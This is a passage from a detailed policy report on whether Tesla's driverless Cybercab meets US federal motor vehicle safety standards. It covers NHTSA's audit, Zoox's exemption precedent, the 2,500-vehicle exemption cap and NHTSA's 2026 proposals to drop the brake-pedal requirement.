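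Under the 2020 notice, a maker still can't certify a car that lacks a part the standard itself requires. NHTSA gave the example of a car without a brake pedal, which a maker could not certify because FMVSS 135 specifically requires a foot control. The maker would need an exemption unless NHTSA changed the rule. If the standard mentioned the pedal only in its braking tests, the maker could certify the car without one. The brake pedal example is the best public evidence against Tesla's certification, and NHTSA published it more than five years before the Cybercab carried a paying passenger.

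No federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel, as NHTSA told Google. The missing steering wheel is easier to defend legally than the missing pedal or mirrors, though it has attracted the most attention.

### Brakes, mirrors and lights

Paragraph S5.3.1 of FMVSS 135 requires a car's service brakes, which slow it in normal driving, to be "activated by means of a foot control". The standard also requires a hand or foot control for the parking brake and a brake warning in clear view of the driver. In the Cybercab, a computer operates both sets of brakes, and passengers can only request a stop.

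Tesla could argue that the Cybercab brakes as well as the standard requires, since its computer can apply the brakes fully and stop the car within the required distance. Google made this argument in 2015. NHTSA accepted that software could count as the driver, but replied that passing the braking tests did not overcome "the plain language of S5.3.1". That provision doesn't mention a driver, so the Cybercab still lacks the required foot control even if software is driving.

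Other parts of the brake standard are easier to meet. For brake pad wear, a maker can either warn the driver or make the wear visible from outside the car. NHTSA told Google it should be able to use the second option, which doesn't depend on a driver.

FMVSS 111 requires mirrors inside and outside the car that give the driver specified views, and a camera image of the area directly behind the car. In its order to Tesla, NHTSA asked whether the Cybercab has mirrors of "unit magnification", meaning flat mirrors that show things at their true size. The Cybercab has cameras instead of mirrors.

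Tesla has a better argument on mirrors than on brakes. In 2016 NHTSA agreed that the views the standard requires for a driver could go to the software instead. It still wouldn't treat Google's car as compliant, because the agency couldn't judge whether the sensors informed the software as well as mirrors inform a person. NHTSA's inability to run a test stopped ruling out certification in 2020. But the standard requires mirrors, and Tesla uses cameras instead. NHTSA also pointed out to Google that a camera on the bumper may cover a different area from an inside mirror. Tesla would have to show that the mirror is only a means of providing the required view and that its cameras provide an adequate one.

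FMVSS 108 requires turn signals to switch off automatically when the steering wheel turns back, and it also requires a manual control that cancels them. Google's car canceled the signal based on the position of the steering rack, which the steering wheel moves in an ordinary car. NHTSA agreed that this design matched the intent of the rule, but noted that the car still lacked the manual control.

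The Cybercab has a steering rack and could cancel its signals in the same way. A button on the touchscreen might count as the manual control, though Tesla hasn't said whether the car has one. FMVSS 108 also requires a way to switch between low and high beams with "a simple movement of the driver's hand or foot". A touchscreen button might meet that requirement too, if someone in the car could use it while the ADS was driving.

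Several other standards assume a driver:

| Standard | What it requires | What the Cybercab has | How Tesla could argue compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | Controls within a belted driver's reach and warnings in the driver's view | One touchscreen facing both seats | The ADS is the driver. It operates the controls and receives the warnings electronically |
| 102, gear display | Gear positions shown in the driver's view | A computer that selects the gear | The ADS already knows the gear, or the touchscreen can show it |
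| 104, windshield wipers | A wiped area measured from the driver's seat | Two seats, neither with fixed controls | The left seat can serve as the reference point |
| 114, rollaway prevention | The brake applied before the car leaves Park | A computer that controls both | The ADS applies the brake first |
| 124, accelerator | Engine power that falls to idle when the driver releases the accelerator | A computer that sets the motor's power | Power falls when the ADS stops requesting it |
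| 207, seats | A seat for the driver | Two passenger seats | Software doesn't need a seat |

In its answers to Google on these standards, NHTSA accepted the argument about the driver's seat outright. It agreed that the brake rule in FMVSS 114 doesn't necessarily require a human foot, but wanted more information on how the software would apply the brake. It refused to treat the person in the left seat as the driver, which is a problem for the wiper argument. For most of the other standards, it accepted the software as the driver but said it couldn't check compliance.

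The letter to Google and the 2020 notice together give Tesla a reasonable case on controls, warnings and the gear display. But NHTSA limited the letter to Google's design and warned that new information might change its answers.

### What Tesla has said

Tesla has said very little about how it certified the car. It told NHTSA that the Cybercabs it put into service comply with all applicable federal motor vehicle safety standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the audit. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reports that in April someone on X asked Tesla's Lars Moravy whether the annual limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles applied to the Cybercab, and he answered "No". In July, an analyst asked whether Tesla needed further changes to federal rules, and Moravy replied, "Short answer, no," according to Basenor's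 *Cybercab Needs No More Federal Approvals*.

These answers show that Tesla chose to certify the car without an exemption, but they don't explain why it thinks a car without a brake pedal complies.

Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch* stated as fact that Tesla had decided some standards "simply don't apply" to a car without human controls. That may be right, but Tesla does not appear to have made the argument in public. When it opened the audit, NHTSA wrote that it would consider how far the certification depended on such decisions, but it did not state that Tesla had made any.

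Basenor offered a different explanation, that Tesla had engineered the Cybercab to comply with "updated" standards. This can't be right for the brakes or mirrors. When NHTSA announced the audit, it listed brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors among the rules it was still changing, and stressed that "existing standards remain in force".

Moravy also said on an earnings call that Tesla had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years, and he called the agency "a partner", Axios reported. But NHTSA could have known about the design all that time without agreeing that it complies.

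### The argument that some standards don't apply

The Safety Act requires a car to meet *applicable* standards, and the argument others attribute to Tesla depends on that word. Some rules cover only vehicles with a particular feature. For example, the rule about applying the brake before leaving Park covers only automatic transmissions that have a Park position. By the same reasoning, rules about a driver's controls would cover only vehicles that a person can drive.

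The federal rules give this reading some support. They define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in a Cybercab fits that description. It is therefore unclear how a rule requiring a mirror to give the driver a certain view would apply to the car.

The purpose of the rules also supports it. The Safety Act requires each standard to meet a need for safety. A brake pedal meets that need in an ordinary car because the driver uses it to stop. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a passenger in a driverless car could press the pedal by accident and interfere with the automated driving system. Google told NHTSA in 2015 that virtually all the standards predated self-driving cars, and the agency agreed that they were written on the assumption of a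 human driver.

Tesla could also appeal to fair notice, the principle that a regulator must make clear what a rule requires before it penalizes a company for breaking it. A company might reasonably claim that rules about "the driver" don't make clear what it must do when there isn't one.

The argument is much weaker for the brake pedal than for the mirrors. FMVSS 135 requires passenger cars to have a foot control for the brakes, with no exception for cars that drive themselves. Tesla also cannot easily claim it lacked notice, since NHTSA specifically addressed cars without brake pedals in 2016 and 2020.

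NHTSA has already rejected the general argument as well. Google suggested that the agency treat the word "driver" as meaningless for its car and not apply any provision that used it. NHTSA instead treated the software as the driver, so the provisions still applied. In 2020 it added that its new position on testing "does not render any FMVSS inapplicable to ADS vehicles".

The argument is also too broad. If the pedal rule doesn't apply to a car without a brake pedal, a maker could leave out the seat belts and claim that the belt rule doesn't apply either. Tesla's defenders could answer that belts still protect passengers, while a pedal in a driverless car protects nobody. That distinction is fair, but it lets the maker decide which safety rules are still useful, and the law gives that decision to NHTSA.

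NHTSA's recent proposals also suggest that the current rules cover the Cybercab. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed that vehicles without manual controls should no longer have to display the gear. In June, the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* described a proposal to "eliminate the mandate for manual brake pedals". Cars without manual controls would hardly need exceptions if the rules didn't already cover them. This is only supporting evidence, since agencies sometimes amend a rule just to remove doubt.

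A court could disagree with NHTSA, whose letters and notices explain its view of the rules but can't change them. Tesla would have a reasonable chance of winning on the gear display and some chance on the mirrors, where the text refers to a driver. To win on the brake pedal, it would have to persuade a court that the rule doesn't require a foot control, even though the text plainly appears to require one.

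### Controls that Tesla could attach and remove

Tesla may instead have argued that the Cybercab complies when fitted with temporary controls. NHTSA asked whether a person could drive the car with such controls, and whether Tesla had used them to certify it. In its questions about individual standards, the agency also asked whether each answer would change with the controls installed.

NHTSA had some reason to ask, since Tesla had temporarily fitted its test Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals. The agency wrote only that the cars in service lack "permanently attached" controls.

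With this argument, Tesla wouldn't need to dispute the meaning of "applicable". A Cybercab with a brake pedal and mirrors attached might meet FMVSS 135 and 111 as written. But removing them could violate the Safety Act, which bars a manufacturer from making required safety equipment inoperative (49 U.S.C. 30122). NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how removing the controls could comply with that ban.

If NHTSA let carmakers install a part to certify a car and remove it before the first passenger got in, it would defeat the purpose of most equipment requirements. But NHTSA's questions aren't evidence that Tesla did this, and the Cybercabs now carrying passengers may never have had a pedal.

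### The audit and Tesla's answer

NHTSA's audit examines whether Tesla had a sound basis for its certificate, not how well the Cybercab drives. The agency's file, numbered AQ26002, gives the opening date as September 3, but some news reports gave it as September 4, the day NHTSA announced the audit. The agency estimated that the audit covers 1,000 cars, though Tesla had listed only 45 Cybercabs in Texas by then. The estimate probably includes cars that Tesla had built but not yet put into service.

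NHTSA investigates only certifications that it suspects may break the rules, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026). The audit therefore suggests that the agency has doubts about the Cybercab, but it isn't a finding against Tesla. NHTSA said it opened the audit because of "public information", and the car's missing pedals and mirrors were visible to the public.

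The agency sent Tesla its Special Order on September 10, with 21 requests, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Besides the questions about temporary controls, NHTSA asked Tesla for:

- every standard it certified the Cybercab to, and how it established compliance with each;
- every passenger-car standard, or part of one, that it contends does not apply, and its full reasons;
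- any evidence that the car does not comply, including tests that Tesla considers invalid;
- the car's SAE level, the number of cars, their operating limits, and Tesla's plans to expand the service.

The question about standards that don't apply may be the most revealing. NHTSA mentioned one possible reason a standard might not apply, which is that it was written without self-driving vehicles in mind. It asked Tesla whether its certification relies on such a claim or on something else. If Tesla answered fully, it has now committed to an explanation under oath.

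Tesla originally had until September 30 to reply. It asked for eight more weeks, until November 25, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Rivers reported on November 6 that Tesla had responded, but the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

Companies often have good reasons to protect test results and engineering analyses, so Tesla's response doesn't show that its case is weak. Competitors would probably gain less from a list of the standards Tesla considers inapplicable. NHTSA can reject a claim of confidentiality and release the material, but it has not published Tesla's answers.

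Tesla would have faced fairly small fines for failing to answer the order. The maximum is $27,874 a day, slightly less than the price of one Cybercab, which comes to at most $10.2 million for a full year. The total is capped at $139,356,994, and Tesla would have had to ignore the order for nearly 14 years to reach it.

More seriously, the Justice Department could have asked a court to force Tesla to answer. A Tesla officer had to sign the answers under oath, and anyone who falsifies or withholds information can face up to 15 years in prison.

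As of late October, the agency had not announced any finding that the Cybercab breaks the rules, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). There was still no public sign of one in early December.

### What NHTSA could decide

NHTSA could accept Tesla's explanation and close the audit. If Tesla's explanation is that the pedal rule doesn't apply, accepting it would mean abandoning the position the agency took in 2016 and 2020. Other companies could then certify cars without brake pedals and build as many as they liked.

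NHTSA noted in 2020 that it can check some requirements by visual inspection, and it could confirm that a car has no brake pedal the same way. If it found an apparent violation, it would first give Tesla a chance to respond. If the response didn't persuade the agency, it would probably seek a recall. Most manufacturers agree to a recall when NHTSA asks, but the agency can order one if they refuse.

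A recall would be awkward because Tesla would have to correct the violation, and it can't add a brake pedal with a software update. Tesla might be able to fit the cars with the controls it used in its test cars, but the design is meant to do without them.

NHTSA could also decide that Tesla failed to use reasonable care. Tesla then generally could not put more Cybercabs on the market under the existing certificate, and the government could ask a court to stop it. Tesla could also face fines of up to $27,874 for each noncompliant car, or about $27.9 million for a fleet of 1,000.

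Tesla's November invitation to order the Cybercab increases its legal risk. The Safety Act bars a company from offering a noncompliant vehicle for sale, so if the Cybercab is noncompliant, Tesla could violate the law before delivering any cars. Once private owners have Cybercabs, a recall would affect them as well as Tesla.

Tesla could end the dispute by applying for an exemption, as Zoox did after NHTSA questioned its certification of a similar vehicle, or it could wait for NHTSA to change the rules. Axios suggested that Tesla may be counting on new rules arriving before the dispute has serious consequences.

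Even if the rules change, each existing Cybercab would still have to meet the standards in force when Tesla built it. But NHTSA would have less reason to demand a recall over a pedal it no longer required. The law also lets Tesla ask to be excused from a recall on the ground that the violation doesn't matter for safety. The longer the audit lasts, the more likely the rules are to change before it ends. Tesla can keep running its Cybercabs in the meantime unless NHTSA or a court stops it.

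## Exemptions from the standards and the case of Zoox

Tesla could settle the dispute over the Cybercab's certificate by asking NHTSA for an exemption, but it could then put only 2,500 of the cars a year into commercial use. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, faced the same choice with a vehicle that also has no steering wheel or pedals. It certified the vehicle in 2022, defended that decision for three years, and then applied for an exemption, which NHTSA granted in July 2026.

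### Grounds, procedure and time limits

The Safety Act lets NHTSA exempt a maker's vehicles from particular standards for a limited time (49 U.S.C. 30113). Lawyers call this a Part 555 exemption, after the regulation that contains the detailed procedure (49 CFR Part 555). The maker has to justify the exemption on one of four grounds, which NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains.

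| Ground | What the maker must show | Limit | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Complying would cause substantial hardship, and the maker has tried in good faith to comply | Open only to makers of no more than 10,000 vehicles in the past year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as what the standard requires | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not unreasonably reduce safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
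| Equal overall safety | The whole vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |

Tesla builds too many cars to claim hardship. The Cybercab is electric, so it might qualify under the ground for low-emission vehicles, which has a looser safety test. But Tesla would have to show that the exemption would help it develop or evaluate such a vehicle, and that is hard to argue when it has already sold millions of electric cars. Zoox used the fourth ground, which suits a driverless taxi best. On any ground, NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act.

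NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments, and then publishes its decision with reasons. A maker whose application is denied can apply again with new evidence. The maker may build the vehicles only during the two-year term, but they may stay on the road after it ends, and the exemption's conditions apply for each vehicle's whole life. If the maker applies for renewal at least 60 days before the term ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. The agency can end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the maker obtained it with false information.

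Few companies had got this far with a driverless vehicle. NHTSA gave Nuro an exemption in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one, according to InsideEVs. When NHTSA announced a faster procedure in June 2025, it conceded that the old one had been "rightly criticized" for taking years.

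The agency now separates the decision to grant an exemption from the detailed rules for running the vehicles, which it puts in an "operational authorization". A maker can start with a few streets and add a city later, as the software improves, without a new application. The drawback is that the public has less say, because the guidance provides for publishing each new authorization but not for inviting comments on it first.

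On July 31, 2026, NHTSA also removed a rule that limited exemptions to vehicles built after the exemption took effect. It used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. NHTSA later gave the public another 30 days to comment at the request of a carmakers' association. The change matters to Tesla because the old rule would have excluded every Cybercab already on the road from an exemption. NHTSA can now include such cars, though it doesn't have to.

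### The demonstration program

NHTSA has a separate power to exempt vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations (49 U.S.C. 30114). Section 30114 does not limit the number of demonstration vehicles, and NHTSA can decide on exemptions by letter. A separate 2015 law lets established carmakers test noncompliant vehicles without asking NHTSA for permission.

For decades the agency used this power only for imports. Between 2016 and 2024 it exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for projects in 31 states, but American companies with similar vehicles had no such option. In April 2025 NHTSA extended the program to vehicles built in the United States, reasoning that the law doesn't mention where a vehicle comes from. NHTSA (2025) announced in August that Zoox had received the first exemption of this kind, a decision that took 60 days.

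In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) barred the company from collecting fares. Zoox had argued that the law doesn't expressly prohibit commercial activity, and the agency had suggested in January 2025 that it might allow some. Under the terms Zoox received, Tesla could have offered free Cybercab rides but not the paid ones it began in September 2026.

### Zoox's certificate and what the inspectors found

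Zoox's robotaxi looks more like a small shuttle than a car. Passengers sit facing each other, and the vehicle drives equally well in either direction. Zoox certified it on June 30, 2022, and that September NHTSA ordered the company to explain how it had decided to certify the vehicle.

Zoox (2022) replied with one of the fullest public versions of the argument that others now attribute to Tesla. It had checked 20 standards with NHTSA's test procedures, another four with minor changes, and three with new ways of applying the controls. Where a standard seemed to require particular equipment, Zoox considered the equipment's safety purpose and how NHTSA had treated new technology. Its answers on individual standards, including the one on brakes, are blacked out.

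Zoox's best precedent was a 1999 decision about hybrid cars that stop and restart their own engines. Read literally, FMVSS 102 prohibited the design, but NHTSA interpreted the rule according to its purpose, so the maker could certify the car while the agency prepared to update the text. The decision shows that NHTSA doesn't always insist on the literal wording. But Zoox adopted a flexible reading on its own rather than getting one from the agency, 18 months after NHTSA had used a car without a brake pedal as its example of a vehicle that a maker could not certify.

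NHTSA opened an audit in March 2023. *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a Philadelphia Inquirer reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that three NHTSA employees visited a Zoox facility in Las Vegas in 2024 with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. That December they reported "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The vehicle had no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defogger. It also had no steering wheel, but that did not break any rule.

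Zoox answered that such equipment makes sense for human drivers but not for a vehicle that a person can never drive. That is a reasonable defense of the missing pedal and mirrors, but it doesn't explain the inspectors' finding that Zoox had also used the wrong type of glass in the windshields, which could matter to passengers in a crash. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Post that this was "a big screwup" and wondered what crash tests might reveal.

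Zoox stayed on the road despite the findings. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, described its strategy to the Post as getting on the road and asking forgiveness later. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, couldn't see how California could let Zoox keep testing without a federal exemption, because the state requires compliance with the federal standards. California's motor vehicle department said only that the federal review was still under way. Texas has a similar requirement, so its officials could take the same position on the Cybercab until NHTSA finishes its audit.

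In June 2025, Zoox changed course and applied for a demonstration exemption "in order to resolve this matter", while maintaining that it had certified the vehicle in good faith (*Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114*, 2025). It applied on the understanding that it could keep operating while NHTSA considered the request.

NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4, on condition that Zoox cover or remove every statement that the vehicle met all the standards. The agency closed the audit the same day. By then the audit covered 64 vehicles, and Zoox had taken the ones not covered by the exemption off public roads. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicle when it could have sought an exemption.

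The audit therefore ended in a settlement, and NHTSA never made a final decision on whether Zoox's certificate was lawful. For Tesla, the case shows that a company can operate for years while NHTSA examines its certificate, and that the agency may settle the matter with an exemption. But Zoox had a few dozen vehicles and charged no fares. Tesla had more than 1,100 Cybercabs on its Texas list by late November and was inviting the public to order more, so a similar settlement would require it to change much more of its business.

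### The July 2026 decision on brakes and visibility

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after it received its exemption for demonstrations. NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) opened a 30-day comment period in March, and the public sent 120 comments. The agency announced the grant on July 30 and published it the next day, just over 11 months after the application. At that pace, Tesla would get a decision in November 2027 on an application filed in December 2026.

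The exemption covers parts of eight standards:

- FMVSS 103 and 104, on defrosting, wiping and washing the windshield;
- FMVSS 108, on lights and turn signals;
- FMVSS 111, on mirrors and the rear view;
- FMVSS 135, on brakes;
- FMVSS 201 and 208, on protecting people in a crash;
- FMVSS 205, on window glass.

NHTSA probably exempted Zoox only from minor parts of the crash-protection standards. When the agency listed the changes it planned to make to FMVSS 201 and 208 for automated vehicles, it mentioned sun visors and warning labels, not airbags or padding.

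NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption because complying would have prevented Zoox from selling or deploying a vehicle "with an overall safety level at least equal" to that of a compliant one. The comparison was of overall safety, so Zoox didn't have to match every requirement separately, and an advantage in one area could make up for a weakness in another.

Zoox argued that it left out the brake pedal because no person would ever drive the vehicle. Safety then depends on whether the brakes respond quickly and strongly enough to the computer and still work after a fault. In its guidance, NHTSA suggests that applicants describe the braking system and its backups, the hardest braking the ADS can command, and the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop from top speed. Tesla has published none of this information for the Cybercab.

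On visibility, Zoox argued that its software doesn't rely on a view through the windshield or on mirrors. The vehicle has ordinary and infrared cameras, radar and lidar, with overlapping views in every direction. Rain on the windshield doesn't affect sensors mounted elsewhere, though they can get wet or dirty themselves. Tesla would have a harder time making the same argument, because it would have to show that cameras alone give the Cybercab an adequate view while NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's software performs when its cameras' view is poor.

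NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026).

The federal standards cover equipment and crash protection, and they contain no test of how well a car drives in traffic. An exempted vehicle must be at least as safe as one that meets those standards, so the exemption gives NHTSA little basis for demanding that the software drive better than a person. The agency is funding a three-year, $5 million project to work on the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Until those standards exist, NHTSA has to control driving quality mainly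 through the conditions it attaches to exemptions.

### What Zoox agreed to

The conditions give NHTSA much more control over Zoox than it has over a company that certifies its own car. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main ones. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases and report each month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and ADS disengagements. It must also be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

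Under the 2025 demonstration letter, Zoox had one business day to report a crash and five to report a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Each month it had to list every unplanned instruction from remote staff, every attempt to reach a safe stop, every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds, and every case of braking harder than 0.5 g. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would disclose how often their remote staff intervene, but under these terms NHTSA could find out from Zoox.

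Tesla could meet some of the conditions on Zoox's commercial exemption more easily than others. Morrison said all of Zoox's remote operators must be in the United States, where Tesla's already work. But Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. Part 555 allows sales, so this restriction is specific to Zoox, which never planned to sell its vehicles. The same restriction would stop Tesla from delivering Cybercabs to the private buyers it began seeking in November.

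A federal exemption also leaves state rules in place. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* reported that paid rides could begin in the city as early as August 10. In California, Zoox still needed permits from two state agencies before it could charge for rides.

### 2,500 vehicles and Tesla's production plans

Tesla couldn't avoid the ceiling by keeping its Cybercabs and selling only rides. NHTSA counts vehicles that a company operates commercially, including taxis with paying passengers, as well as the ones it sells.

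A limit of 2,500 vehicles a year leaves Zoox, which has a few dozen, plenty of room to grow. Two years' allowance, or 5,000 vehicles, would even cover a fleet the size of Waymo's, which had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. But Tesla designed the Cybercab for mass production. In October 2024, Musk told investors that the company was aiming for at least 2 million a year. At that rate, a factory running around the clock would reach the annual limit in about 11 hours.

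Tesla is far below that rate, but the ceiling would still affect it soon. Its Texas list grew from 45 Cybercabs in early September to 1,107 on November 26, or about 90 a week. At that pace, Tesla would use up a year's allowance of 2,500 in just over six months. The list is only a rough guide to production, since Tesla may have built some of the cars long before it listed them. Selling 2,500 cars a year at the advertised price of $29,990 would bring in about $75 million, far too little to support a car factory.

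Tesla therefore had a strong commercial reason to certify the Cybercab instead of applying for an exemption, whatever its legal reasoning. InsideEVs wrote in July that Tesla "would need similar approval" to Zoox's. This is the outlet's own reading of the rules, and it will be correct only if Tesla's certification turns out to be invalid.

### Whether to raise the ceiling

The main argument for a higher ceiling is that the present one applies regardless of a company's safety record. Even if Zoox sent NHTSA two years of excellent reports, the agency couldn't let it deploy more than 2,500 vehicles in a 12-month period. A company that can't plan for a large fleet also has less reason to design a vehicle around passengers rather than adapt an ordinary car as Waymo has done.

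Supporters of Zoox's application made two broader arguments that would also favor a higher ceiling. MEMA (2026), a trade association for vehicle suppliers, wrote that controlled exemptions let companies check new safety systems in real use. Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, that China leads in the number of automated vehicles on the road and the miles they drive, and that granting such applications would help the United States compete. Competition is a reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't show how many vehicles can safely be allowed.

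The case for a low ceiling is that it limits the harm if NHTSA's judgment is wrong. Every vehicle in a fleet can run the same faulty software. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, urged NHTSA to reject Zoox's application entirely, partly because an attacker might interfere with the vehicles' controls. An attack that worked on one vehicle might work on all of them, so the potential damage grows with the fleet.

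A rough calculation shows how much the ceiling affects the evidence and the risk. Suppose each taxi covers 50,000 miles a year, and that human drivers on the same roads would cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the national average.

| Taxis | Miles a year | Deaths a year at the human rate | Deaths a year at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 125 million | 1.5 | 3 |
| 90,000 | 4.5 billion | 54 | 108 |

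A year of driving by 2,500 taxis would provide a lot of data on minor crashes, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a system as safe as human drivers from one twice as deadly, because the expected numbers of deaths, one and a half and three, are too close. With 90,000 taxis, the difference would be obvious within months, but dozens of people might have died by then. Raising the ceiling in steps, as each fleet's record justifies it, would avoid many of those deaths. NHTSA did this on a small scale in 2025, when it let Zoox run no more than 50 demonstration vehicles at a time until the company had reported on a full month of driving.

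Only Congress can change the ceiling. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised it in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed its own version. A new SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in 2026 by Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, would raise it to 90,000. After the Zoox grant, Baker Donelson wrote that efforts in Congress to update the rules for automated vehicles appeared to have stalled. By early December there was no public sign that Congress had raised the ceiling. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

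Other bills from 2026 address different problems. A House committee's draft of the BUILD 250 Act would require makers of automated trucks and buses to document that their vehicles are at least as safe as ones with human drivers. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would give fire and police departments a hotline that companies must answer within 30 seconds, and the power to keep driverless cars out of an emergency area for up to 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

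The ceiling may matter less if NHTSA changes the standards. When it announced the Zoox exemption, the agency said individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes rewriting the rules on brakes, mirrors and other equipment.

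## The proposals to rewrite the federal standards

Federal law did not change when Tesla began testing the Cybercab in Austin. On June 26, 2026, NHTSA published a proposed rule that would let carmakers leave the brake pedal out of vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. It asked for comments by July 27, then extended the deadline to August 26 at the request of the law firm Varnum. The law firm Sidley pointed out in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that carmakers have to meet the existing brake standard until a final rule takes effect.

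Some news reports gave a different impression. For example, Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported the day before publication that the agency "is dropping" the requirement.

By early December there was no public sign that NHTSA had finished any of its 2026 proposals for cars without manual controls. It issued 14 final rules on June 3, but those removed obsolete text, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The interim rule of July 31 changed which vehicles an exemption can cover, but not the standards themselves. NHTSA last issued a final rule adapting the standards to driverless cars in 2022.

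### The 2022 rule on occupant protection

NHTSA published that rule on March 30, 2022, and it took effect on September 26. It updated 13 standards on how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. Several of them set different requirements for the driver's seat and the front passenger's seat, so it was unclear which ones applied to the left front seat of a car with no steering wheel. The rule treats that seat as a passenger seat, so the maker must protect the person in it like any other front passenger. Both seats in a Cybercab must meet the front passenger requirements.

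The rule also defined "manually operated driving controls" as controls that an occupant can reach and use to steer a vehicle or set its speed, continuously and in real time. Sidley called the definition the "linchpin" of the 2026 proposals because each proposal makes an exception for vehicles without such controls.

The 2022 rule did not cover the standards meant to prevent crashes, including those on brakes, mirrors and lights. The agency already knew about this problem when it asked the public how to remove obstacles to driverless cars and gave the foot brake as its first example (NHTSA, 2019).

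The 2022 rule took two years from proposal to final version. At the same pace, the brake rule would become final in June 2028. NHTSA may move faster this time, because the 2022 rule contained more than 15,000 words of new regulatory text and the first of the 2026 proposals are much shorter. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* suggested that NHTSA may have kept those early proposals simple to finish quickly.

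### Who could leave out the brake pedal

Under the proposal, a vehicle without manually operated driving controls would need neither a foot brake nor a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Waymo taxis with steering wheels, and the test Cybercabs that have a wheel and pedals, would still need both. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told CNBC that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in a vehicle no person will ever drive (Carscoops, *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel*, 2026). The rules on accelerators need no such change because no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, as NHTSA confirmed (Cannon, *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, 2026).

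If an occupant can steer continuously with the Cybercab's on-screen joystick, the car might count as having manual controls, and Tesla would then have to fit a foot brake. Tesla could argue that the joystick is locked during rides and suits only short moves. That argument would be weaker for privately owned cars if their owners get a tool for driving a stuck Cybercab whenever they like.

The proposal would require on-board systems, instead of a pedal, to operate the brakes, so a maker could not build a vehicle whose brakes respond only to outside commands. Tesla's remote staff could still drive a stuck Cybercab because the car's ADS can also brake.

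NHTSA would also redefine the "service brake control". The term would still mean the pedal in an ordinary car, but in a car without one it would mean the part that turns an electronic command into physical braking force. The electric actuators at the Cybercab's wheels appear to fit this definition.

### One emergency stop under both procedures

NHTSA does not propose to change any stopping distance. The basic test is a hard stop from 100 km/h (62 mph) on a dry road with cool brakes, and the car must stop within 70 meters. FMVSS 135 gives the limit for other speeds as a formula, with V in kilometers per hour and the distance S in meters:

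S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

At 100 km/h, the first term is 10 meters, which allows about a third of a second for the brakes to take hold. The second is 60 meters, which corresponds to slowing by 6.4 meters per second every second.

Under the existing procedure, a test driver brings the car to 100 km/h and presses the pedal. An instrument on the pedal measures the force, which may not exceed 500 newtons (112 pounds). The measured distance starts when the driver begins to apply force. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car at a steady 7 m/s². The car covers 8.3 meters before it begins to slow and 55.1 meters while braking, so it stops in 63.4 meters and passes.

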